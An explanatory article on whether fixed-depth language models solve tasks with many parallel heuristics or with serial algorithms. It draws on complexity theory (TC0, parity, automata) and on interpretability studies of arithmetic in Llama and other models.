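# Wide shallow heuristics versus serial algorithms inside fixed-depth language models

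## What happens in one forward pass, and what counts as a heuristic or an algorithm

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. A *forward pass* is one run of the input through the network, ending in one next token. To write a paragraph, the model makes a forward pass, appends the chosen token to its input, and repeats this until the text ends. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with the same structure but its own learned weights. Its designers normally fix the number of layers before training, so each forward pass uses the same number of layers whether the question is hard or easy.

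This allows many computations in parallel but few in sequence. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers with roughly 14,000 neurons in each. Yet models of this kind answer, in a single pass, questions that most people would work through in steps, such as 226 minus 68 or the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They might run a short procedure step by step through the layers, or they might apply many rough rules at once and add up the results. Researchers want to know which of these happens in a forward pass, on which tasks, and whether the small number of layers is the reason. The answer matters in practice because a procedure and a set of rough rules fail on different inputs, so anyone who hopes to predict or audit a model needs to know which one it uses.

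### Layers, heads and neurons

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. That vector is the starting state of the token's *residual stream*, and every layer changes the stream by adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks from within, write the update at layer k in two steps:

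h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

Here hₖ is the stream after layer k, Attn is the layer's attention part, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is its other part. The final state is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added, so a hundred weak contributions can add up to one strong preference for an answer. Each term in the sum also depends on the terms before it, so layer 20 can use what layer 10 computed. The architecture permits both kinds of computation, and we can only tell which one a model has learned by examining it after training.

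Attention moves information between positions in the text. Each layer has several *attention heads* that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then copies a weighted mixture of information from them into the current position's stream. It has no access to later positions.

The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its units, called a *neuron*, measures how well the current stream matches one pattern. If the match is good, the neuron adds one fixed vector to the stream, scaled in proportion to the match. All the neurons in a layer do this at the same time.

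*Serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the result of the one before. *Width* is how much computation can run in parallel at the same step.

### Why a late result reaches an early layer only as text

Information in a transformer moves only up to higher layers and forward to later positions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a head in layer 3 can therefore draw on earlier tokens only through their residual streams at that depth. The output of the MLP in layer 25 is available only to layers 26 and up, at the same position and later ones.

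Suppose a model computes in layer 25 that Dallas is in Texas, but the neurons that link Texas to Austin are in layer 15. The model has both facts but can't combine them in that forward pass, because layer 15 has already run by the time layer 25 produces "Texas". If the model outputs "Texas" as a token, that token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, where every layer can use it.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) build on this fact in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They argue that in a standard transformer, a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. Each token in the chain of thought, if chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the residual stream holds thousands of numbers.

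A *looped transformer* departs from this plan by running the same layers several times before it emits a token, which raises its serial depth without adding weights. Reports in September 2026 suggested that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way, but *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) treats this as rumour. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. So even if Astra is looped, it takes a bounded number of steps per token. Sheffield and colleagues also find that serial depth in open-weight models mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

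### Two meanings of "circuit"

Researchers use the word "circuit" for two different things, and mixing them up causes real confusion once the talk turns to size and depth.

Barez and colleagues define a *model circuit* as a subgraph of a trained network's computation. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP layers, and its edges are the flow of information between them. Researchers usually look for the smallest set of components that still carries out a given task.

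In complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, a *logic circuit* is a network of gates joined by wires. Each gate performs one simple operation on one or two values. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to an output. Circuits of the same size can have different depths. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven two-input gates in any arrangement. Adding the numbers one after another gives a depth of seven, but adding them in pairs, then adding the pair sums in pairs, then adding the two remaining sums gives a depth of three.

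### Four tools, on one subtraction

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "226 − 68 =" as its running example. Llama 3 8B processes the prompt as four tokens and completes it with 158. The study uses all four basic tools for looking inside a model.

*Activation patching* tests what a component causes by replacing its activity on one input with its activity on another. Nikankin and colleagues first ran a prompt such as "21 + 17 =" and stored every component's activity. Then they ran "226 − 68 =", replacing the activity of a single head or MLP layer with its stored activity. If this makes 158 less likely and 38 more likely, that component matters for the calculation.

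*Ablation* means switching a component off, for instance by holding its activity at zero or at its average, to see what the model loses. The team set everything outside their candidate circuit to its average over many arithmetic prompts, and the model kept most of its ability to pick the right answer.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property off a model's activations. Here, probes for the answer were highly accurate only at the last position, after the "=" sign, and only from layer 16 on.

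The *logit lens* takes the matrix that normally turns the final state into token scores and applies it to a vector from the middle of the network. Nikankin and colleagues applied it to the vectors that individual neurons add to the stream. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and the vector it adds raises the scores of number tokens in that range.

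Patching and ablation change the computation, so they can give evidence about causes. Probes and the logit lens show only that information can be read from the activations, and later layers may never use it. All four methods can mislead, and ruling out these errors takes some care.

### Heuristics and serial algorithms

The neuron in layer 24 is a good example of a *heuristic*, a cue that raises the chance of the right answer without carrying out the full rule. It narrows the candidates to about thirty numbers, but no further. Nikankin and colleagues use the term *bag of heuristics* for a collection of such cues whose separate contributions add up to pick an answer. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each slightly raise the score of 158, and together they make it the highest-scoring answer.

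*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) gives a checkable definition of a heuristic. Let g be the correct rule for a task. A rule f built on simple cues is a heuristic if it disagrees with g on at least one input. The paper's task was to say which of two quantities is larger, for example 110 cm or 1.2 m. Comparing only the numerals gives 110 cm, while comparing only the units gives 1.2 m, the correct answer. Each cue is often right but sometimes wrong. The bag of heuristics is a weighted sum of cues, A = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …, and the sign of A gives the answer.

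Their example also shows how similar a bag of heuristics and an exact rule can be. In base-10 logarithms, the numerals in "110 cm or 1.2 m" differ by about +1.96 and the units by −2. The total is −0.04, which correctly makes 1.2 m the larger. Adding the same two cues at full precision and with equal weights is therefore the correct rule. Whether a mechanism that adds cues is a bag of heuristics depends on whether those cues are coarse.

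The heuristics were coarse in the models that Sasaki and colleagues tested. For close comparisons of metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, a linear predictor given only which numeral was bigger and which unit was bigger explained 76 per cent of the variance in the model's preferences. The exact margin between the two quantities explained 2 per cent. The researchers add that such a good fit describes the model's behaviour at a high level but does not identify the underlying mechanism.

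A *serial algorithm* is a procedure whose later steps use the results of its earlier steps. The standard example comes from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the forward pass that produced "Austin", they found a group of features representing Texas. Features for Dallas activated this group, which combined with features for "capital" to push the model toward "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento", as one would expect if the second step uses the first step's result. They also found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step path in the same forward pass.

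### From lookup table to serial program

These mechanisms fit on a rough scale, according to how much of the work consists of steps that build on one another. The sum 47 + 38 can illustrate it:

| Mechanism | How it gets 85 | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Finds the stored entry for the pair (47, 38) | 10,000 entries for numbers up to 99, and almost no steps |
| Bag of heuristics | Adds up cues such as "the result is in the eighties" and "the result ends in 5" | Many cues and few steps |
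| Parallel algorithm | Solves several small exact problems at once and combines the results | A moderate amount of machinery and few steps |
| Serial program | Adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 | Very little machinery, and more steps as the numbers get longer |

The lookup table is an extreme case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a table of every possible input gives any function a shallow logic circuit, but one of exponential size. Claims about how much depth a task needs are therefore meaningful only with a limit on size. At the other extreme, the serial program is the smallest of the four and fits worst into a fixed stack of layers.

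"Parallel" and "heuristic" are different properties. Whether a procedure is parallel depends on which steps have to wait for others, while a heuristic is a procedure that sometimes gives the wrong answer. The scale therefore doesn't run from bad to good, or from guessing to reasoning.

A parallel procedure can be exact. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes an addition module in a neural network that splits a sum into smaller sums of remainders. For 6 + 8, the module computes in parallel that the remainder is 0 after division by 2, 4 after division by 5, and 4 after division by 10. These remainders determine that the last digit is 4, and remainders for further divisors can distinguish 14 from 4 or 24.

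A serial procedure can be approximate. For example, a navigator who works out each position from the previous one, using an estimated speed and heading, follows a strictly serial method, but the error tends to grow with every leg. Parallel computation is therefore not evidence that a model is guessing, and a model that computes an intermediate step may still fail on unfamiliar inputs.

A bag of heuristics can also work in stages across layers. Some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found respond to just one of the two numbers, and often add features for later layers to process instead of raising the scores of answers directly. A single network can also combine everything on the list except the table. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes a small transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues trained to find paths through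 trees. Its attention heads run a serial algorithm, climbing the tree from the goal one level per layer. The network handles separate stretches of the path in parallel at other token positions. When the tree is too deep for the available layers, it supplements the climb with a heuristic that looks one step ahead.

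## How much step-by-step computation a fixed number of layers allows

A forward pass through 26 layers takes far more than 26 steps, because each layer rescales the stream, compares positions, mixes their information and runs an MLP, in that order. The exact number depends on what counts as one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues settle this by treating the network as a logic circuit whose wires carry real numbers instead of bits. A gate may combine two numbers by adding them, multiplying them or picking the larger or smaller one. It may also apply a simple function to one number, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The depth of a network f is then:

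Depth(f) = the minimum, over all circuits of polynomial size that compute f, of the circuit's longest path

"Polynomial size" means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of weights, which rules out giant lookup tables.

*Opaque serial depth* is the largest serial depth between two points where a person could read what the model is doing. In an ordinary transformer those points are the input and output tokens, so the measure covers one forward pass. A model that fed its raw activations back into itself would have a much higher opaque serial depth, because the count would continue from pass to pass.

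Their small example is an MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- **First hidden layer, 2 steps.** Every neuron multiplies the input by a weight, then applies a ReLU.
- **Second hidden layer, 4 steps.** Every neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights in parallel (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies a ReLU (1 step).
- **Output, 3 steps.** The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them in pairs (2 steps).

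The total is 9 steps. Width hardly affects it. With 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer, the two sums would take 10 steps each instead of 2, and the total would be 25.

For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the same method gives an upper limit of 4,490 steps for the 1B model, which has 26 layers, and 11,662 for the 27B model, which has 62. Both figures assume the longest input the model accepts, but length has little effect, and doubling the input adds only eight steps in the 1B model.

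Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote down one circuit per model and measured its longest path, so neither number measures how much depth the model uses. A shallower circuit might compute the same function, and finding the shallowest one is generally intractable. Their automatic calculator, which misses some ways to reduce depth that they found by hand, gives a depth of 5,728 for the same 1B model.

The bigger problem is that the bound depends only on the architecture. A Gemma with random weights, which does nothing useful, has the same bound as the trained one. Training could leave half the layers adding almost nothing to the stream without changing the bound. Many of the steps are also routine operations, such as rescaling the vector. A typical layer of the 1B model takes 169 steps, with 71 for attention and 28 for the MLP. The four normalisations, which do the rescaling, take another 68, and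 adding the results to the stream takes the last 2.

The bound shows that Gemma 3 1B can't do a task in one pass if the task needs 100,000 operations in a row and has no shortcut.

### What stays within reach as the input grows

It is hard to show that no shortcut exists for any real task. Complexity theorists approach the problem by fixing the network and letting the input grow, so that a procedure needing one layer per token eventually runs out of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a precise version of this limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, showing that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate one pass of a fixed transformer.

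A *threshold gate* takes any number of bits and checks whether at least k, or at most k, of them are 1. One gate can therefore count across the whole input. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve when their depth stays constant and their size grows at most polynomially with the input. Transformers fit into this class because attention computes weighted averages, and threshold circuits can do the necessary sums and divisions in a fixed number of levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow only two inputs per gate, so they count a sum over T tokens as log₂ T steps, and their bound grows with the length of the input while the TC0 bound stays constant.

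The theorem requires that, for an input of n tokens, every number inside the transformer have only on the order of log n bits and its sub-networks run in a similarly small amount of memory. Merrill and Sabharwal consider this realistic, since models store numbers in 16 or 32 bits and GPT-3 read 2,048 tokens. Without a limit on precision, a single number could encode the entire input, and earlier work had shown that transformers with infinite precision can run any computer program. According to Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, the bound is stricter if precision doesn't grow with the input at all. Transformers then fall within AC0, the constant-depth class that has only AND, OR and NOT gates.

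The theorem also concerns inputs that grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may easily solve a "hard" problem when the input is short, so we can't use the theorem to draw conclusions about three-digit subtraction. The bound covers only a fixed number of passes, so it no longer applies once a model can take its own output as input, as in a chain of thought.

The simulation is proved, but claims that transformers *cannot* do some task usually also need the assumption that the task lies outside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples of such tasks include solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable. They note in footnotes that the first lies outside TC0 if TC0 differs from P, the problems solvable in polynomial time, and the second if TC0 differs from NP.

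The most important assumption for step-by-step computation is that TC0 differs from NC1. NC1 contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. One such problem is tracking where each of five cups ends up after a long list of shuffles. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed transformer can do this for lists of every length.

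*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation as widely believed but unproved. Theorists were far from a proof in June 2026, when *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* noted that they lacked strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth three. Altabaa and colleagues still had to assume the separation in October.

This could change quickly. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP in November, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s. He also mentions that the two companies had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about what computers can't do fast. Conjectures of this kind can therefore be either proved or refuted, and the fact that one is widely believed is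 weaker support than it used to be.

### Four circuits for the parity of eight bits

The size of a shallow solution depends on the task and on the available gates. For example, parity is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The obvious method is serial, reading the bits one at a time and flipping the answer at every 1. An XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, performs one such flip.

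| Circuit for 8 bits | Gates | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Loop of XOR steps | 7 | 7 |
| Tree of XOR gates | 7 | 3 |
| OR of ANDs | 128 ANDs and 1 OR | 2 |
| Threshold circuit | 9 | 2 |

The tree is free, as it was for adding eight numbers, because XOR gives the same result however one groups the bits.

The third circuit is close to a lookup table. Each AND gate outputs 1 for exactly one string with an odd number of ones, such as 10110000, and the OR gate outputs 1 if any AND gate does. Each AND gate has to check every bit, because if it skipped one, it would output 1 for both values of that bit, and one of the two strings has an even number of ones. So the circuit needs a separate gate for every odd string, and 128 of the 256 strings are odd. For 100 bits it would need about 6 × 10²⁹ gates. Extra levels reduce the size, but for any fixed number of levels of AND, OR and NOT gates, the size of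 a parity circuit still grows faster than any polynomial. This result dates from the early 1980s and doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

The threshold circuit is just as shallow and small. Four pairs of gates compare the number of ones with 1, 3, 5 and 7. In each pair, one gate fires if the count is at least that number, and the other fires if it is at most that number. Both gates fire if the count equals the number, and otherwise only one does. So four gates fire if the count is even and five if it is odd, and a ninth gate checks whether at least five fired. For 100 bits, this design needs 101 gates.

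Going from depth 3 to depth 2 thus requires exponentially many gates with one set of gate types and almost no extra gates with the other. A transformer is closer to the second set. Liu, Ash and colleagues show in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that a single layer can compute parity. Attention counts the ones by averaging over the positions, and the MLP determines whether the count is odd or even.

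### Shortcuts for automata

Parity is the simplest case of a much larger family. An *automaton* has a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here qₜ is the state after t symbols and σₜ is the t-th symbol. The definition looks serial, and a network could follow it literally with one layer per symbol. Liu and colleagues call a solution a *shortcut* if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the input.

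"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton with a depth that grows logarithmically with the input length. The network combines the symbols' effects instead of tracking the state step by step. In the game of following a ball under shuffled cups, for example, "swap the first two, then swap the last two" amounts to a single shuffle, which can be worked out without knowing where the ball is. The network merges neighbouring moves into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. Seven rounds are enough for 100 moves, and the width doesn't have to grow with the number of moves.

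A transformer can simulate some automata with a number of layers that doesn't grow with the length of the input. In 1965, Krohn and Rhodes published a theorem that any automaton can be broken into simple parts, much as a number can be factored into primes. In *solvable* automata, the only parts are counters that wrap around, like a clock, and memory cells that an input can reset. One transformer layer can simulate either kind of part, and the number of layers needed to connect them depends only on the number of states. In the general construction, however, the bound on the MLP's width is doubly exponential in the number of states and also grows with the length of the input.

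That is a worst case, and some tasks need far fewer layers. Liu and colleagues found a two-layer solution for a walker on a line who moves left or right unless a wall is in the way. The automaton for the five cups, by contrast, isn't solvable, and no transformer of constant depth and polynomial width can simulate it unless TC0 = NC1.

The team then trained small GPT-2-style models, with 1 to 16 layers, to simulate 19 automata on sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences of the same kind, even for shuffles of five objects. As the theory suggests, the models needed more layers for automata in which the order of moves matters.

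But these solutions were brittle. The parity models trained on strings in which about half the bits were ones, and their accuracy fell as that share changed and dropped sharply on longer strings. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates its state symbol by symbol, remained perfectly accurate on both tests. Liu and colleagues suspect that the transformers count the ones and then look up whether the count is odd, so they fail on counts that were rare in training. If so, the networks learned an incomplete version of an exact parallel algorithm, which would be a heuristic by Sasaki and colleagues' definition. Transformers that learned to write out the state after each symbol, with attention biased toward recent tokens, avoided both failures.

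### What a missing layer costs

In 2026, several groups asked what happens to a network that has fewer layers than a task seems to need. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, studied networks that must combine k elements of a group. A group is a set of operations that one can chain and undo, such as rotations, shuffles or addition on a clock face. They compared three designs:

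- A network with a single hidden layer has to combine all k elements at once, and the width it needs grows exponentially with k.
- A recurrent network takes k steps, with a width that doesn't depend on k.
- A deep network merges neighbours in log₂ k layers, and each merge needs the same number of neurons however long the sequence is.

For adding k digits modulo 10, their formula for the first design gives 5(k + 1)2ᵏ⁻¹ neurons, which is 30 for two digits and 28,160 for ten. Part of this growth comes from the type of neuron they analysed, which applies a polynomial to a weighted sum of its inputs. About 90 threshold units could do the ten-digit task in one hidden layer by comparing the total with every value from 1 to 90. But this method doesn't work for shuffles, because a total discards the order of the inputs.

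Marchetti and colleagues also found that trained networks too narrow for an exact solution performed well with partial solutions. Their efficient deep solutions are theoretical constructions and don't show that training finds such solutions.

Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues (2026), in *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models*, measured how wrong a network is on tasks it provably can't solve exactly. Their theory covers state-space models, relatives of the transformer that carry a running state along the sequence. Over a short stretch of input, the error with k layers scales as ε to the power 2ᵏ, where ε is below 1 and measures how strongly the input drives the state. If ε is 0.5, this factor is 0.25 with one layer and about 0.000015 with four. So a model with too few layers to solve a serial task exactly can still be almost right on short inputs. For sequences of at most T symbols,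 log₂ T + 1 layers are enough for an exact solution, though the state may have to be exponentially large in T.

Trained transformers do run out of depth as sequences get longer. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. One of their tasks was to multiply together a sequence of even permutations of five objects. There are 60 of these, and the ceiling is the accuracy of a random guess, 1 in 60. (A proof of this without conditions would also separate TC0 from NC1, so at logarithmic precision the ceiling must rest on that conjecture.)

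Small transformers that wrote out the running product solved every length tested, up to 128. Erasing that chain before the model answered reduced accuracy to chance, and replacing it with filler tokens can't take a model beyond TC0. Models trained without a chain did well on short sequences, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones, and models with more layers stayed accurate up to greater lengths. This last result was observed directly, so it would hold even if TC0 equaled NC1.

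Depth is only one of the obstacles. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do with the performance of real ones on 19 kinds of task. They treated membership in TC0 as a prediction that a task is easy, although Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem only rules tasks out. The TC0 predictions were right for 10 of the 19 tasks when four-layer transformers were trained and tested on inputs of the same size. The transformers failed both tasks predicted to be hard, which involved finding paths through graphs, and learned 8 of the 17 predicted to be easy. One failure was a task of chained lookups, where each lookup determines the next. The transformers managed one lookup at every input size and two only on the shortest inputs, but never managed three.

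Nine threshold gates can compute the parity of eight bits, but the four-layer models didn't learn to do it either. With 65,536 training examples, they reached only 50 to 59 per cent accuracy on the training data itself, where guessing gives 50. Liu and colleagues' models had learned parity on strings of 100 bits, probably because they received the correct running answer at every position. Altabaa and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained transformers to check whether a graph contains a given edge. The transformers learned the task only after receiving feedback on every edge instead of just the final answer.

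## Arithmetic by many small rules

Subtracting one three-digit number from another is such a small task that limits on depth rule out almost no method of doing it. A 32-layer model could borrow from column to column, combine exact remainders in parallel, or add up rough cues. Nikankin and colleagues examined Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J to see which of these methods they had learned. None of the four models had extra training on arithmetic.

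Each prompt consisted of two numbers from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operators and an equals sign. Each number and each answer was a single token, so the model had to complete the whole calculation in one forward pass. The researchers searched for the model's circuit using only prompts it answered correctly, so their findings describe how it succeeds. They studied Llama 3 8B in most detail and saw the same broad pattern in the other three models.

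### Finding the parts that calculate

The team used activation patching to score every attention head and MLP layer. If r is the right answer and r′ is the answer to the prompt that supplies the patch, the score is:

E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

P is a probability before the patch, and P\* is the same probability after it. For a patch from "21 + 17 =" into "226 − 68 =", the two answers are 38 and 158. Doubling the probability of 38 and halving that of 158 gives a score of 1. A patch that changes neither probability scores 0.

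The high-scoring components show how the numbers move through the network. The first MLP layer acts on each number separately. One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8. A head in layer 16 then copies information about the first number to the last position, a head in layer 15 does the same for the second number, and a head in layer 2 does so for the operator. From layer 16 on, the MLP layers at the last position produce the answer. Addition, subtraction and division need only 6 of the model's 1,024 heads, while multiplication needs 20.

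The team then ablated the heads outside this circuit and measured its *faithfulness*. This is the right answer's score divided by the highest score of any token, rescaled so that the intact model gets 1 and a model with everything ablated gets 0. The circuit averaged 0.96, with multiplication lowest at 0.90. Faithfulness is not quite the same as accuracy, but an average below 1 means that a wrong token scored higher than the right one on some prompts. The circuit also includes every MLP layer in the model, so it is not small at the level of heads and layers.

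When the team patched neurons one at a time, very few had a large effect. Keeping the top 200 in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5 per cent, was enough for high faithfulness. This amounts to 3,200 neurons per operator across 16 layers. About 45 per cent of each operator's important neurons are unique to it.

Many researchers believe that networks spread each concept over many neurons, so treating single neurons as the unit of analysis is open to dispute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this choice. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement, and circuits built from specially trained features were no more compact.

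### What a neuron responds to

For each important neuron, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activity against both numbers in the prompt and used the logit lens to see which answers it promotes. They distinguish two kinds of rule:

- A **direct heuristic** depends on both numbers and raises the scores of fitting answers. The layer 24 neuron for results between 150 and 180 is one.
- An **indirect heuristic** depends on only one of the numbers and often feeds later layers. One addition neuron in layer 16 is active when the numbers are small, yet the tokens it promotes most include 922, 873 and 753, which no sum of two numbers up to 300 can reach.

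The team then sorted the rules into five types by what triggers them:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | The result lies between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The result is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | The result has a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | Both numbers are equal, so a subtraction gives 0 |
| Several results | A division gives one of a few unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 or 7 |

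An automatic procedure matched neurons to rules. For a rule that applies to k of the possible prompts, the procedure takes the k prompts on which a neuron is most active and counts how many the rule covers. For direct heuristics, it instead ranks prompts by the neuron's activity multiplied by the score its output gives the right answer. A neuron counts as implementing a rule if the overlap is at least 60 per cent, and one neuron can match several rules. By this standard, 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operator fit at least one type of rule.

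That figure is a little less impressive than it sounds. The list includes 83 possible remainder rules for each operand and another 83 for the result, and having so many rules makes matches easier to find. A neuron can also meet the threshold while missing up to 40 per cent of the prompts it should respond to. The researchers set this threshold by judging false matches by hand, because there are no correct labels to check against.

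### 226 − 68, rule by rule

A simplified example shows how rough rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose that three rules apply to "226 − 68 =":

1. The result lies between 150 and 180.
2. The result ends in 8, because 16 − 8 = 8.
3. The result leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 3, because 226 leaves 1, 68 leaves 2, and 1 − 2 is equivalent to 2.

The range rule allows 31 numbers. Only 158, 168 and 178 also end in 8, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 2. No rule depends on another's result, so a network can apply all three at the same time.

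The rules in the model add to scores instead of eliminating candidates. With invented weights for the same three rules, the totals might look like this:

| Candidate | In range (+2) | Ends in 8 (+1.5) | Remainder 2 (+1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 168 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 178 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 155 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 248 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

A lead of 1 makes a token about 2.7 times as likely, so 158 is the most likely answer, but 168 and 178 keep a fair share of the probability. If the remainder rule did not fire on this prompt, all three would be equally likely. The actual model spreads the computation over many more neurons, so it depends less on any one of them.

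Three rules would make this subtraction exact if they always fired when they should, but the model's neurons are unreliable. A neuron that should fire whenever the first number is even might fire for most even numbers but not for 226.

### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested the account with two ablation experiments. In one, they switched off all the neurons that matched a given heuristic, then retested the model on 100 prompts to which the heuristic applied and 100 to which it didn't, all of which the model had answered correctly before. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, on the prompts where the heuristic applied, and by less on the others. The researchers offer two reasons why the model still got about two thirds of the first group right. Some neurons don't respond to many of the prompts they should, so removing them has little effect on those prompts,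 and several unrelated heuristics contribute to each answer.

In the other experiment, the team took a single prompt, listed the heuristics that should apply given its two numbers and answer, and switched off the neurons that best matched those heuristics. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. The effect appeared in all four models and was stronger in the two Llamas than in Pythia and GPT-J.

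Correctly predicting which neurons a particular sum depends on is good evidence that the labels are meaningful. It is weaker evidence that the mechanism is heuristic, because removing the relevant parts of an exact algorithm built from remainders and ranges would also break it.

The model's errors are more direct evidence on that. Llama 3 8B gets 97 per cent of additions right but only 84 per cent of multiplications. The failures seem to come from weak support for the right answer, as when the remainder rule fails in the example above, rather than from too few heuristics. The team compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The failed prompts had *more* matching neurons on average, but together those neurons raised the score of the right answer by less. That difference was slight, though, and a sample of 100 prompts leaves much of the failure unexplained.

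### How the rules develop in training

A network might first learn a proper algorithm and later replace it with heuristics, or the reverse. Nikankin and colleagues checked for this in Pythia-6.9B, using copies of the model that its developer, EleutherAI, published from many points in its training. They examined the model every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest point with good arithmetic performance, to the end of training at step 143,000.

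The final heuristics built up gradually over this period. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would survive to the end accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristics' total contribution, and the rest slowly lost importance. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so the researchers call a second, independent algorithm "unlikely".

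Deng et al., in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, describe a similar build-up for multiplication, in which models first learn shortcuts that need only a few of the input tokens and then add more complex ones. A separate question is why training would favour a growing set of shortcuts over a short exact procedure.

The Pythia history can't reveal a mechanism that appeared and disappeared before step 23,000. Pythia is also bad at arithmetic. Even at the end of training, it gets only 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions right, and its 75 per cent on division is due in large part to half of the prompts having the answer 0. A model that had learned arithmetic well might have a different history.

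### Rules, digits and tokens

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their study. They chose the categories by looking at activity patterns, so they may have picked out the rules that are easy for people to recognise. They also studied models that treat a number such as 226 as one token, whereas the column method taught in schools depends on separate digits.

Neurons can also be chosen without starting from a list of rules. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) selected neurons by how well their outputs line up with the model's internal representation of the sum, and traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18 that work with positions on circles. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) recovered 17 of those 28 with a method that takes less compute.

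Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, propose that many of the heuristics are parts of a more orderly process that works digit by digit. They looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one column, and found largely separate groups for units, tens and hundreds. They then ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578, but gave the units neurons the activity they had on 261 + 512 = 773. If those neurons control only the units digit, the answer should change to 573. Llama 3 8B switched to the expected answer in 51 per cent of such tests for units, 33 per cent for tens and 68.5 per cent for hundreds. The rates in the 70B model were about half as high.

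About 60 per cent of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of these groups, compared with the 1.5 per cent that Nikankin and colleagues needed, so each swap replaced a large part of the layer's activity.

The groups also don't carry. When the team substituted the units activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, the model shifted mainly toward 572, which has the new last digit but not the carried ten, and much less toward 582, which has both. Unlike in the school method, the columns seem to work in parallel, and some other part of the model handles carries.

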